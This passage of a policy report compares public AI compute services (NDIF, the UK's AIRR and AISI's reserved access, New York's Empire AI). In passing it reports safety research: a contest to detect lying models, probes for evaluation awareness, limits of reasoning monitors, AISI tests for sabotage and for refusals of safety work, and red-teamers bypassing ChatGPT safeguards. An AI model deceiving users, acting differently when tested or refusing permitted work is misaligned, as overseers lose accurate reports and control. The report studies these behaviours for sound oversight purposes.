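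Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with loading a private copy of a model on a university cluster, using models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF avoided the loading but added a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more. The researchers also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over many contributors' computers. The two were about equally fast for ordinary queries, but NDIF was much faster for experiments that change activations, because Petals has to send the internal states to the user and back.

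Sharing a model is safe only if one user's changes don't affect another's results. On NDIF, the graph alters the calculation for a single request without changing the underlying model, and users work with a copy of the parameters. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, also lets researchers experiment on a remote model, but it allows them to run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF said that NNsight 0.5, which it pre-released in June 2025, can run any code inside an experiment, so the service presumably now relies on further protections.

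### Machines, models and users in 2026

The service runs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes the original plan to use the centre's new DeltaAI machine, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still lists DeltaAI as the host. NDIF's home page in June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, instead names Delta, the machine covered by the Utah team's NAIRR award. The page lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each, an older and weaker chip.

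These 32 GPUs can supply about 280,000 GPU-hours a year, a quarter of them on the H200s. One of the training runs by Tice and colleagues would occupy the H200 node for several months, so NDIF is very small by the standards of public compute. Renting eight H200s at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $175,000 a year, while the grant averages $2.25 million a year, so most of the money probably pays for engineers, software and training, including workshops run with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF therefore supplies some of the skilled help that NAIRR applicants have to find for themselves.

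In June 2026, NDIF had the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models ready for immediate use. It listed Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which apparently means it loads them on request. The H200 node has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough for either of these larger models but not both. Some open-weight models now have a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model would need 2,000 gigabytes, more than the node has, although storing the parameters at lower precision would help.

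The four models on the home page were also one and a half to two years old by then. NDIF hosts others, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises deployment on demand, including of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Still, the shared service saves the most when many people want the same model, and a model that only one team wants takes up memory that others could use.

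A NAIRR applicant writes a proposal and waits for a decision, whereas NDIF's *Get Started* requires users only to register for a free key. Memory is the scarce resource, so the main allocation decision is which models to keep loaded. The project team decides this, and an external board of eleven people, most of them academics, advises it on strategy. In autumn 2025 the team also ran a pilot in which researchers could apply to have other models loaded. NDIF doesn't reserve any capacity for safety work. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives examples of research done with the service, including studies of how language models process sentences and represent concepts across languages. This is basic science, some of which may later help safety researchers.

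Usage is hard to measure. The NDIF home page lists more than 110 papers, but that total covers NNsight as well as NDIF, and researchers can run NNsight on their own GPUs. Elsewhere, NDIF lists 32 papers as "research using NDIF", which may be closer to the number that needed the shared machine.

Access to the hardware requires an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States, but anyone can use the software to set up a similar service. *eDIF* (2025) is a feasibility study for a European version, carried out on university machines in Erlangen, Germany, with technical advice from the NDIF team. A government that wanted to keep its prompts and results secret could run the software on its own computers.

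### Safety research on open models

The clearest case of safety research on NDIF is a July 2026 contest to build lie detectors for AI models, described in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The contest ran on NDIF, so teams didn't need their own GPUs. It offered $50,000 in prizes and was supported by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and by Amazon Web Services. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted the answer the same model gave consistently when nothing pushed it to lie.

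EleutherAI, the research group that also donated GPU-hours to the NAIRR pilot, was one of 19 teams that took part. The suspect models came from three open-weight families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a detector could read conversations, query the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's internals.

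The contest scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. EleutherAI's black-box detector, which mostly had the trusted model check the suspect model's claims against its own knowledge, reached 0.926 on the public validation data. Adding signals from the suspect model's internals raised this to 0.945. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, scoring about 0.95 without internals and 0.97 with them.

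Access to internals therefore helped surprisingly little. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations. Each scored lies as more honest than true statements on at least one kind of data it had not been trained on. These results are mildly encouraging for outside testers who can only query a model.

The contest results don't support broad conclusions, because most of the lies were factual claims that a small model could check. EleutherAI expects this approach to work less well as suspect models become more knowledgeable than the models judging them. It would also struggle with an agent that misleads its user by leaving something out of a report. Internals may matter more in those cases, but the contest did not test this. NDIF was also useful to the black-box teams because it hosted the lying models.

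Two other studies show what researchers can do with open weights, whether on a shared service or on their own machines. One weakness of safety testing is that a model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests. The model therefore represents the difference internally, though this doesn't prove that it acts on it.

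*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before they answer, which some developers monitor for signs of bad intentions. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the study found a point in the reasoning after which steps seemed to have no causal influence on the final answer. Before that point, the answer was often still unsettled. A monitor that gives every step equal weight could therefore be processing a lot of text that has no effect on the answer. The results for this model come from mathematics problems, and harder tasks may produce less of this reasoning after the answer is settled.

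### What open-weight models can stand in for

NDIF cannot host closed models such as Claude or GPT, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. The usual reply is that open models are only months behind, so researchers will soon enough be able to study an open model with abilities similar to those of today's best closed models.

In the summer of 2026, AISI measured the delay for cyber abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, China's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released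 in November 2025. AISI had fewer simulated attacks than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence.

The estimate is specific to the models and tests AISI used. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on writing exploits, code that takes advantage of security flaws. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the biggest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them.

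AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Developers choose what to train for, and progress in cyber work may be unusually easy to copy because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Skills such as persuading people or planning biology experiments are harder to score automatically, so open models could be either further behind or closer on them.

A deeper difficulty for safety research is that an open model can match a closed model's test scores without sharing its character. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had different developers and training data, and could differ in whether they deceive users or recognise tests even if they solved the same tasks. Researchers can use open models to develop methods and to find out whether a problem can occur at all, but not to establish that a particular closed model is free of it. Open models are also worth studying for their own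 sake, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards, and no one can recall them after release.

A company could let outsiders examine a closed model's internals without giving them the parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a proposal from the NDIF group, argues that the company could run NNsight on its own servers and accept experiments from researchers, much as NDIF does. Unlike the host of a model anyone can download, the company would have to block requests that copy the parameters out. It would also have to vet users, since seeing the internals can help someone get around a model's safeguards. At least one company already does something similar for its own staff with Garçon, so the main obstacle is probably getting companies to permit outside access.

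## The UK AI Research Resource and the AI Security Institute's reserved access

The British government has promised to set aside computing time for AISI's safety work on the supercomputers of its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Neither NAIRR nor NDIF reserves time for safety work. AIRR gives researchers, public bodies and companies free use of machines at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) created it with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. In the second half of 2026, DSIT's role in the programme passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

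### The machines

Most of the known capacity is in Isambard-AI, on the outskirts of Bristol. It cost the government £225 million, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, in 1,362 nodes of four. Each chip combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so an hour on a GH200 is roughly comparable to an hour on an H100. The full machine opened to users in August 2025, less than two years after the government confirmed the funding.

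Cambridge's first contribution was Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. On 15 October 2026, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its entry-level call, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Cambridge built Zenith with Dell and AMD. *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a study that used both Isambard-AI and Zenith, credits part of Zenith's funding in its acknowledgements to a second public programme, the National Compute Resource, so AIRR users probably get only some of Zenith's time. UKRI's call gives no GPU count for Zenith, so the calculations below cover only Isambard-AI.

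Running continuously, 5,448 GPUs supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, or 38 million if they are in use 80 per cent of the time. Either figure is at least twice what the donations to the NAIRR pilot would buy in total, by the earlier estimate.

The university rates Isambard-AI at just over 21 AI exaFLOPS, or about 3,900 trillion calculations per second for each chip. The per-chip figure is more than 12 times the A100 rating given earlier, mostly because of a difference in counting method. The 21 exaFLOPS figure matches Nvidia's rating at 8-bit precision with a technique that skips zeros. At ordinary 16-bit precision, the machine's peak is about 5.4 exaFLOPS.

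### The plan for 2030

In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT committed over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030. It planned to buy more supercomputers, rent cloud capacity for sudden peaks in demand and seek partnerships with private companies. If performance is measured the same way as Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS, the target would take about 109,000 GH200 chips, or fewer newer chips.

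The largest purchase announced so far is a £750 million supercomputer, which the government presented in June 2026. (This is separate from the general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, for which the roadmap had also promised up to £750 million.) DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), an invitation to possible hosts, splits the budget into £350 million for established hardware and the data centre, and £400 million for specialised chips. The first part should start work in early 2028 and the second in the financial year 2029/30. By the end of July 2026, DSIT had not chosen a site. DSIT intends to keep control of the access policy, whoever hosts the machine.

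The specialised chips are for inference, which means running trained models. This could suit safety work well, because agent evaluations consist almost entirely of inference, and DSIT names agents among the intended uses. Interpretability researchers are less certain to benefit. They need to read and change a model's internal signals, and most of their software runs on conventional GPUs, so a novel chip that only produces answers quickly could be of little use to them. The £350 million portion probably matters more for their work.

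### Power compared with a frontier training site

A GH200 chip draws up to about a kilowatt, so Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips draw about 5.4 megawatts at full load. Cooling adds about 6 per cent, according to the University of Bristol. The chips and cooling therefore need roughly 6 megawatts, and storage and networking add somewhat more.

Companies and governments are building much larger sites for frontier AI. In the roadmap, DSIT said that the United States, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries were building AI campuses of more than one gigawatt each. One such campus could power about 170 machines like Isambard-AI. Even the new British supercomputer, at 20 to 30 megawatts, would draw only 2 to 3 per cent as much. A campus may also run models for paying customers, which would make it larger than the cluster that trains any one model. But its newer chips do more work per watt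 than Isambard-AI's GH200s, so the gap in computing is wider than the gap in electricity.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an export rule that the US government briefly adopted in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All of Isambard-AI would take about a year and a half to perform that many operations at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, a reasonable efficiency for a large training run. The UK cannot train a frontier model on AIRR in any useful time, but a public tester does not need to. Isambard-AI could complete one of the runs in *Alignment Pretraining* in under four hours if the work spread perfectly over all its chips.

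Judging by the power figures, the new machine would need roughly four to six times Isambard-AI's rated speed per watt to supply nearly all of the 400 exaFLOPS still missing from the 2030 target. Better chips might make that possible, with Zenith and rented cloud capacity supplying some of the total. But chipmakers also raise their ratings by quoting them at ever lower precision. If DSIT counts the new machine that way, researchers could get well under 20 times as much useful work.

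### The routes to computing time

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and UKRI's calls describe four routes for outside applicants. Two further tracks go through government bodies.

| Route | Applicants | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 | 3 months | First use of AI supercomputers, testing of code and methods |
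| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Developing AI products before launch |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams from any sector | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | New algorithms, tools and early-stage products |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | AI for science |
| Sovereign AI track | Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund | No figure given | Set by the fund | National capability and growth |
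| AISI track | AISI and researchers it selects | No figure given | Set by AISI | AI safety and security |

A Gateway award equals four or five GPUs running for three months, close to what the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues already had. But the user can spend the hours on several hundred GPUs at once, or on a model too large for a small cluster. Its 10,000 GPU-hours would cover eight to ten studies the size of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, or half of one *Alignment Pretraining* run. The largest Open Access award would cover 70 such runs. Thirty-four awards of that size would fill Isambard-AI for a year.

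One member of a joint UKRI and BIST team reads each Gateway application and assesses whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, "missions" or other policy priorities. The team then sorts applications into three tiers and allocates computing time every two weeks. When good applications request more time than is available, the team draws lots, giving priority to top-tier applicants who have never used AIRR. Successful applicants should be able to start about a month after they apply.

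Applicants for the larger awards in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the call for AI Open Access, review each other's proposals. Each applicant scores up to five, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to return the reviews on time. UKRI arranges the review groups so that applicants' scores don't affect the ranking of their own proposals. It again uses a partial lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold, and makes the final decision with DSIT.

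The lottery may help unusual safety projects, because reviewers often disagree about unfamiliar work and a proposal that only just passes the threshold still has a chance. However, UKRI asks Open Access applicants to show previous use of GPUs, which favours established groups.

Like NAIRR, AIRR gives its users no money. Universities pay nothing for the computing, but other organisations doing applied research must cover part of the project's total cost. In the Gateway route, the value of the computing can be at most 70 per cent of that total for a small organisation and 50 per cent for a large one. At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 GPU-hours are worth $25,000, so a small safety organisation would need about $11,000 of other eligible costs. An organisation with paid staff could meet this condition, but a few volunteers could not.

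### The residence rule and the missing priority

All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. The rule protects the taxpayers who funded the machines, but it fits safety research poorly. If a team in Bristol finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users, people everywhere benefit, and the companies best able to apply it are mostly American or Chinese. Applicants can reasonably argue that British people use those models too, since the rule does not require the benefits to stay in the country. But a team in Nairobi or Toronto with a better idea cannot use AIRR unless it works through a British partner. AISI gives grants to researchers abroad under a separate programme.

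A larger obstacle is that none of the open routes lists AI safety as a priority. For Open Access, UKRI lists engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The last includes new algorithms and software tools, so a safety researcher could apply under it. However, reviewers score proposals partly on how well they fit the priority areas, and a study of sabotage by AI agents would compete with work that fits them more obviously.

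Gateway is broader, and UKRI's examples of possible topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions, detect bias or protect privacy. These overlap with safety research, but UKRI particularly encourages only work on the six government missions, such as economic growth and clean energy, and on eight industrial sectors. Rapid Access is for companies developing products, so it would suit a start-up selling safety tools better than a group studying why models misbehave.

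Safety researchers use Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol mentions a project on how to train AI agents to be secure and how easily others can corrupt them. *Alignment Pretraining* also used the machine. But only the AISI track gives projects priority for being about safety, so safety projects are in a weaker position than they were in NAIRR's first call, whose stated theme was safety.

### Demand and supply

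Users took some time to fill the machines. Before the full Isambard-AI opened, researchers could use a first section with 168 chips. From January to early June 2025, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on it, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The chips could have supplied about six times as many hours in that period, although a new system always loses some time to testing.

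The consultancy London Economics later evaluated AIRR's opening phase for the government. As Salmon reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026), the consultancy counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found that capacity had met demand during the period it studied. It also warned that demand was starting to reach the system's limits, particularly because of start-ups supported by Sovereign AI.

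Over 200 start-ups applied to the Sovereign AI fund for computing time in the three months after its launch, and together they requested more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. In three months, one group of users therefore requested 1.4 times the machine's annual maximum, or 1.75 times a more realistic 38 million hours.

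These requests overstate what the companies will use. Computing time is free to them, so they have good reason to ask for a lot, and the first months' requests probably included a backlog. The fund does not say over what period the companies wanted the hours, and it will reject many requests. But even if it granted a quarter of the hours requested, start-ups would take more than 40 per cent of a year's realistic supply. The fund responded by doubling the amount available to its companies, but it has not published the amount before or after the increase.

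Salmon also summarises a forecast of national demand by Technopolis, another consultancy. Technopolis put current British demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of present demand. These figures are hard to reconcile with existing machines, since 15 per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours a year, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. The 15 per cent may refer to something other than hours, such as the share of users. Technopolis also drew its respondents disproportionately from existing users of national facilities. The forecast is good evidence that demand will grow, but is little help in deciding how many GPUs AIRR should buy.

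### What the government guaranteed AISI

AISI was expected to use Isambard-AI from the start. Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, named the institute among the expected beneficiaries, according to ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer*. DSIT made this a formal commitment in the 2025 roadmap, where the fifth of ten actions is to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit.

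DSIT expected AISI to use the computing to evaluate models, attack their safeguards and analyse risks from frontier AI. It argued that this work must be independent, flexible and large-scale, and needs reliable computing in secure environments. AISI therefore allocates its computing time itself, without having to submit plans to UKRI or enter a lottery, but remains accountable for how the time is used.

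DSIT promised AISI only "sustained capacity" sufficient for its mission. It did not specify a share of the machines or a number of GPU-hours, and there seems to be no later published figure. Either half of Isambard-AI or a few dozen chips would be consistent with that promise. The lack of a number mattered little while the machine had time to spare, but it matters more now because the same action gives an equal guarantee to start-ups that have asked for more than the whole machine.

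With only about 1 per cent of Isambard-AI reserved, AISI could keep one of the largest open-weight models running all year on a public computer, without the model's developer seeing the questions. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI tested in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At two bytes per parameter, it needs 5,600 gigabytes of memory, far more than NDIF's largest node has. Isambard-AI has about 864 gigabytes per node, so seven nodes would be enough, or about 15 if the model must fit in the faster memory attached to the GPUs. Fifteen nodes are about 1 per cent of the machine.

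### What AISI has run on the machine

The clearest evidence of AISI's access comes from outside researchers. In September 2026, Geodesic Research, which relies on philanthropic funding, published *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. The paper's acknowledgements state that AISI made the work possible by granting the researchers access to Isambard-AI. AISI presumably drew on its own allocation, which would make it a small funding body for safety research as well as a user of the machine.

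The same project also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and to run the models that graded the results. The researchers could train the model under study on the public machine, but they still depended on companies for the other steps.

There is much less evidence of AISI's own use. *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), its best-documented recent study of alignment, does not name a computing facility. The study tested whether four closed models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude) would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played the users and simulated the results of the tools. The models had to run on their developers' own machines, so the study may have needed hardly any GPUs from AISI.

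Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the Claude models often openly refused to help with safety research they considered objectionable. The team also checked whether models suspected they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 26.5 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 per cent when it reasoned first. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but may have suspected a test in reasoning the team could not see, since they had access to the full reasoning of only the Claude models. More computing power would not have given them that access.

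The test of Kimi K3 may not have used AISI's reserved time either. AISI and its American counterpart published their results on 23 July 2026, but Moonshot had only promised to release the full weights by 27 July. Unless the testers received the weights early, they must have queried a version that Moonshot hosted.

AISI may well do far more work on Isambard-AI than its publications show. It has good reasons to keep some tests secret, and routine work such as running agents' tools rarely appears in a paper. But outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the government has kept its guarantee, or whether AISI needs more computing power than it gets.

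### No right to demand a model

AISI's legal position is weaker than its technical one. Ministers created it in November 2023 without legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI can't make a company disclose information, change a model or delay a release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that AISI can't compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

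Relying on companies' goodwill has worked fairly well so far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the head of AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, describes how the group got past the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and reported the problems to OpenAI, which could then try to fix them. Companies benefit from this free expert help, but they might be less open with an inspector who could use the findings to block a product.

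Voluntary access to companies' models is least reliable when the risks are greatest. A company that suspects its model has serious faults, or is racing a competitor to release, can give AISI less time or less access. AISI could complain publicly, but the company might then refuse it access to the next model.

A foreign government can also cut off access that a company is willing to give. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from American users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department exempted certain trusted partners for one model two weeks later, and international access to the other returned on 1 July. A law giving AISI the right to test models sold in Britain would not have helped,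 because Anthropic could not lawfully have complied during those weeks.

British ministers have meanwhile accepted more computing from the companies whose models AISI tests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million of backing. According to Collins's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply £200 million of this in credits, a nominal value nearly equal to the cost of Isambard-AI. Relying on the two companies for biodefence gives the government another reason to avoid a dispute with them about testing, although the laboratory does different work from AISI and nothing suggests that the companies attached conditions concerning AISI to their support.

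On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). To find out whether a company's model meets that standard, the state would need a tester with a right to examine it. AISI can use Isambard-AI to study open-weight models without anyone's permission, but those models lag several months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

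### Reserved time or open competition

AISI could instead apply for computing time in open competition. It would then have to explain what it wants to learn, and outside experts could reject weak plans. Other projects could also use the hours that AISI didn't need. A reservation removes these checks, and any idle GPU in AISI's share is wasted when hundreds of other projects want it.

However, open competition would not work for testing new models. A Gateway applicant waits about a month and may lose the lottery, while a company may offer a model only shortly before its release. Open Access would also compromise confidentiality, because AISI would have to send its plans to competing applicants, possibly including AI companies. A proposal to test whether a model can help design a pathogen would reveal which dangers the government was worried about. The stated priorities would count against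 AISI too, because finding a fault in an American model does little for British industrial strategy.

The government can also provide urgent capacity by pausing Open Access projects, a right UKRI and DSIT reserved for when "urgent national requirements" arise. This would take no capacity from other users in quiet months, and AISI's permanent share would not have to cover its busiest week. But it would not help with research that needs steady computing power for months, such as training models to see how deception develops. It would also become unpopular if AISI used it for every major model release, since these now come every few weeks.

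The case for reserving time for AISI is weaker when AISI gives that time to others. Geodesic's work did not need secrecy or access at short notice, and other safety researchers might have used the same hours better. No open call gives priority to safety, so researchers who want priority must persuade AISI. AISI's focus moved from safety in general towards national security when the government renamed it in February 2025, and researchers who work outside that focus, or who want to check AISI's methods, have no similar sponsor. UKRI could reduce this dependence by adding AI safety to its Open Access priorities, which would require no new machine.

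For AISI's own tests, a fixed minimum would be more useful than the present open-ended promise. Five per cent of Isambard-AI is about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year at full use. That could keep three models of Kimi K3's size running continuously and still leave enough time for about 40 training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. AISI could return unused hours to the general pool every two weeks, when UKRI allocates time to Gateway projects. It could also publish the total it used each year without revealing which models it had tested.

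## Empire AI: New York's university consortium

Empire AI is a computing centre in Buffalo shared by ten universities and research institutes in New York State. The state provides most of the money. A non-profit corporation runs the machines, and most of its board comes from the member institutions. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the project in January 2024, with the aim of promoting research in the public interest and creating jobs. Empire AI's mission includes studying the problems AI creates, but it has no duty to support safety research. In November 2026 New York launched a separate AI safety centre that will use Empire AI's machines.

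### Money and members

The original plan combined up to $275 million from the state with more than $125 million from other sources, according to *EmpireAI Supercomputer* from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI). Columbia, Cornell, New York University and RPI were each to contribute $25 million, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. The other founders were the state and city university systems, SUNY and CUNY, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute.

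Three more members joined in 2025: the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025) put their contribution at $50 million, alongside another $90 million of state capital and $25 million from SUNY for ten years of operations. By June 2025 the consortium's total funding exceeded $500 million, including up to $340 million of state capital, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ. Joining has therefore cost private institutions roughly $17 million to $25 million each, which few small colleges or non-profits could pay.

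HR&A Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study for the supporters' group Friends of Empire AI, puts construction and equipment at $196 million between 2024 and 2027. The rest of the $500 million presumably covers running costs and later hardware, since the consortium's plans extend over a decade.

### The machines and the building

Empire AI is expanding in three stages.

| Stage | Capacity | Start of use | Site |
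|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 144 H100s and 48 H200s, up from 104 H100s | October 2024 | University at Buffalo's existing downtown computing centre |
| Beta | 288 B200s, a newer chip | August 2026 | Existing research building on the university's medical campus |
| Gamma | At least five times Alpha and Beta, by HR&A's estimate | Expected in late summer 2028 | New centre of 46,000 square feet on the North Campus |

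Alpha opened nine months after Hochul's announcement. Dinki (2024) reported for the University at Buffalo that this was 18 months ahead of schedule. The Simons Foundation provided expert staff and donated the hardware, and the university already had a computing centre to house the hardware. Beta, which cost $40 million, took longer. HR&A had expected it in early 2026, but the dense new chips needed extra work on power and cooling, according to Route Fifty's *Empire AI is already making rapid progress in drug discovery* (2026).

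The permanent building is about two years late. In mid-2025 Empire AI still expected to complete it in 2026. Hochul exempted the project from the pause she ordered in July 2026 on state permits for very large data centres. Construction officially began on 19 November 2026, and the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the opening date, more than four and a half years after the announcement. Bristol's machine, which is much larger than New York's, took less than two years. New York got a useful machine quickly by relying on a donor and an existing campus, but neither could supply a site for a much larger one.

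Alpha and Beta together have 480 GPUs, according to the hardware list in Columbia University's *Empire AI*, and can supply at most 4.2 million GPU-hours a year. For billing, the consortium counts an hour on a B200 as two hours on an H100, which makes the two machines equivalent to 768 H100s. Isambard-AI has about seven times that capacity. Hochul was therefore wrong to say in November 2026 that New York's safety researchers would have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector", quoted in Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026).

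The state also says that Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI. By the consortium's billing rate, Beta has about five and a half times the capacity of the original Alpha and three times that of the upgraded Alpha. The billing rate determines how much time researchers can use, but it doesn't measure speed and may undervalue the new chips.

Beta suits research on very large models. Each of its B200 chips has 192 gigabytes of memory, so 32 of them could hold Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The chips come in racks of 72, so the model would fit in less than half a rack.

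### Who runs it

The consortium is a New York non-profit corporation, according to CNYBJ. In January 2026, Empire AI's *Governance* page listed board representatives from nine universities and medical schools, counting SUNY and its Buffalo campus separately. The chair is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. Other outside directors include a technology executive and an investor. NYSTAR, a state office that supports technology research, and the Simons Foundation each have an observer on the board.

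Observers normally have no vote, so the state has less direct control than its share of the money suggests. SUNY's seats give public universities a say, but their representatives also have to look after their own campuses. In Britain, by contrast, the government department that pays for the AI Research Resource sets its access policy. New York can still attach conditions to new money, which the consortium will probably need over the coming decade.

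### How members share the time

Each member institution receives the same amount of computing time and divides it among its own researchers. Harrison (2025) explains in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* that one service unit covers an hour on an Alpha GPU or half an hour on a Beta GPU. Researchers also use units for data storage. Alpha and Beta together supply about 6.3 million units a year. Each institution's share is 700,000, which makes nine shares, although the consortium now has ten members.

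Harrison, the consortium's interim executive director, expected about 35 projects per institution, averaging 20,000 units each. That would be enough to run 2.3 H100s all year, fewer than the four GPUs that the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use for days at a time. But researchers can use their units on many GPUs at once, so an average project could run Kimi K3 on 32 of Beta's chips for about 13 days, or complete one of the training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*. Columbia starts its projects with no more than 2,000 units, enough for one study like *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, and considers requests for more individually.

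Unlike NAIRR, Empire AI charges for its computing. A service unit costs $0.50, a fifth of the $2.50 rental price used earlier for an H100-hour. Columbia pays half of the $0.50 for its researchers, so an *Alignment Pretraining* run would cost a Columbia team $5,000 instead of $50,000. A project that has used up its units can continue in a free queue, but the system may interrupt its jobs whenever paying users need the machines.

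Even with these charges, demand exceeds capacity. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* tells unsuccessful applicants that there were "many more proposals than the system can support". The consortium began enforcing the limits on 1 October 2026. Equal shares protect smaller members from larger ones, but they also mean nobody compares a proposal from Columbia with one from CUNY. One university could reject a strong safety project while another, with computing time to spare, accepts a weaker project on any subject.

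### Who cannot use it

In 2024 Hochul's office said that non-profit organisations and small businesses would have access, according to The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper. The current rules exclude them. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* requires a project leader to be on the faculty or staff of a member institution, and everyone on the project to have a current association with a member and live in the United States. The executive director can make exceptions, but according to the Buffalo guide, external collaborators cannot have accounts.

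A small college outside the consortium, a safety non-profit or a state agency therefore has no ordinary way to apply. A regulator who wanted to test a model would have to find a willing professor at a member institution to do it. Belonging to SUNY does not guarantee equal access either. The system has 64 campuses but only one institutional share, and when the state provided funding to widen access in 2025, it named only four campuses: Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook.

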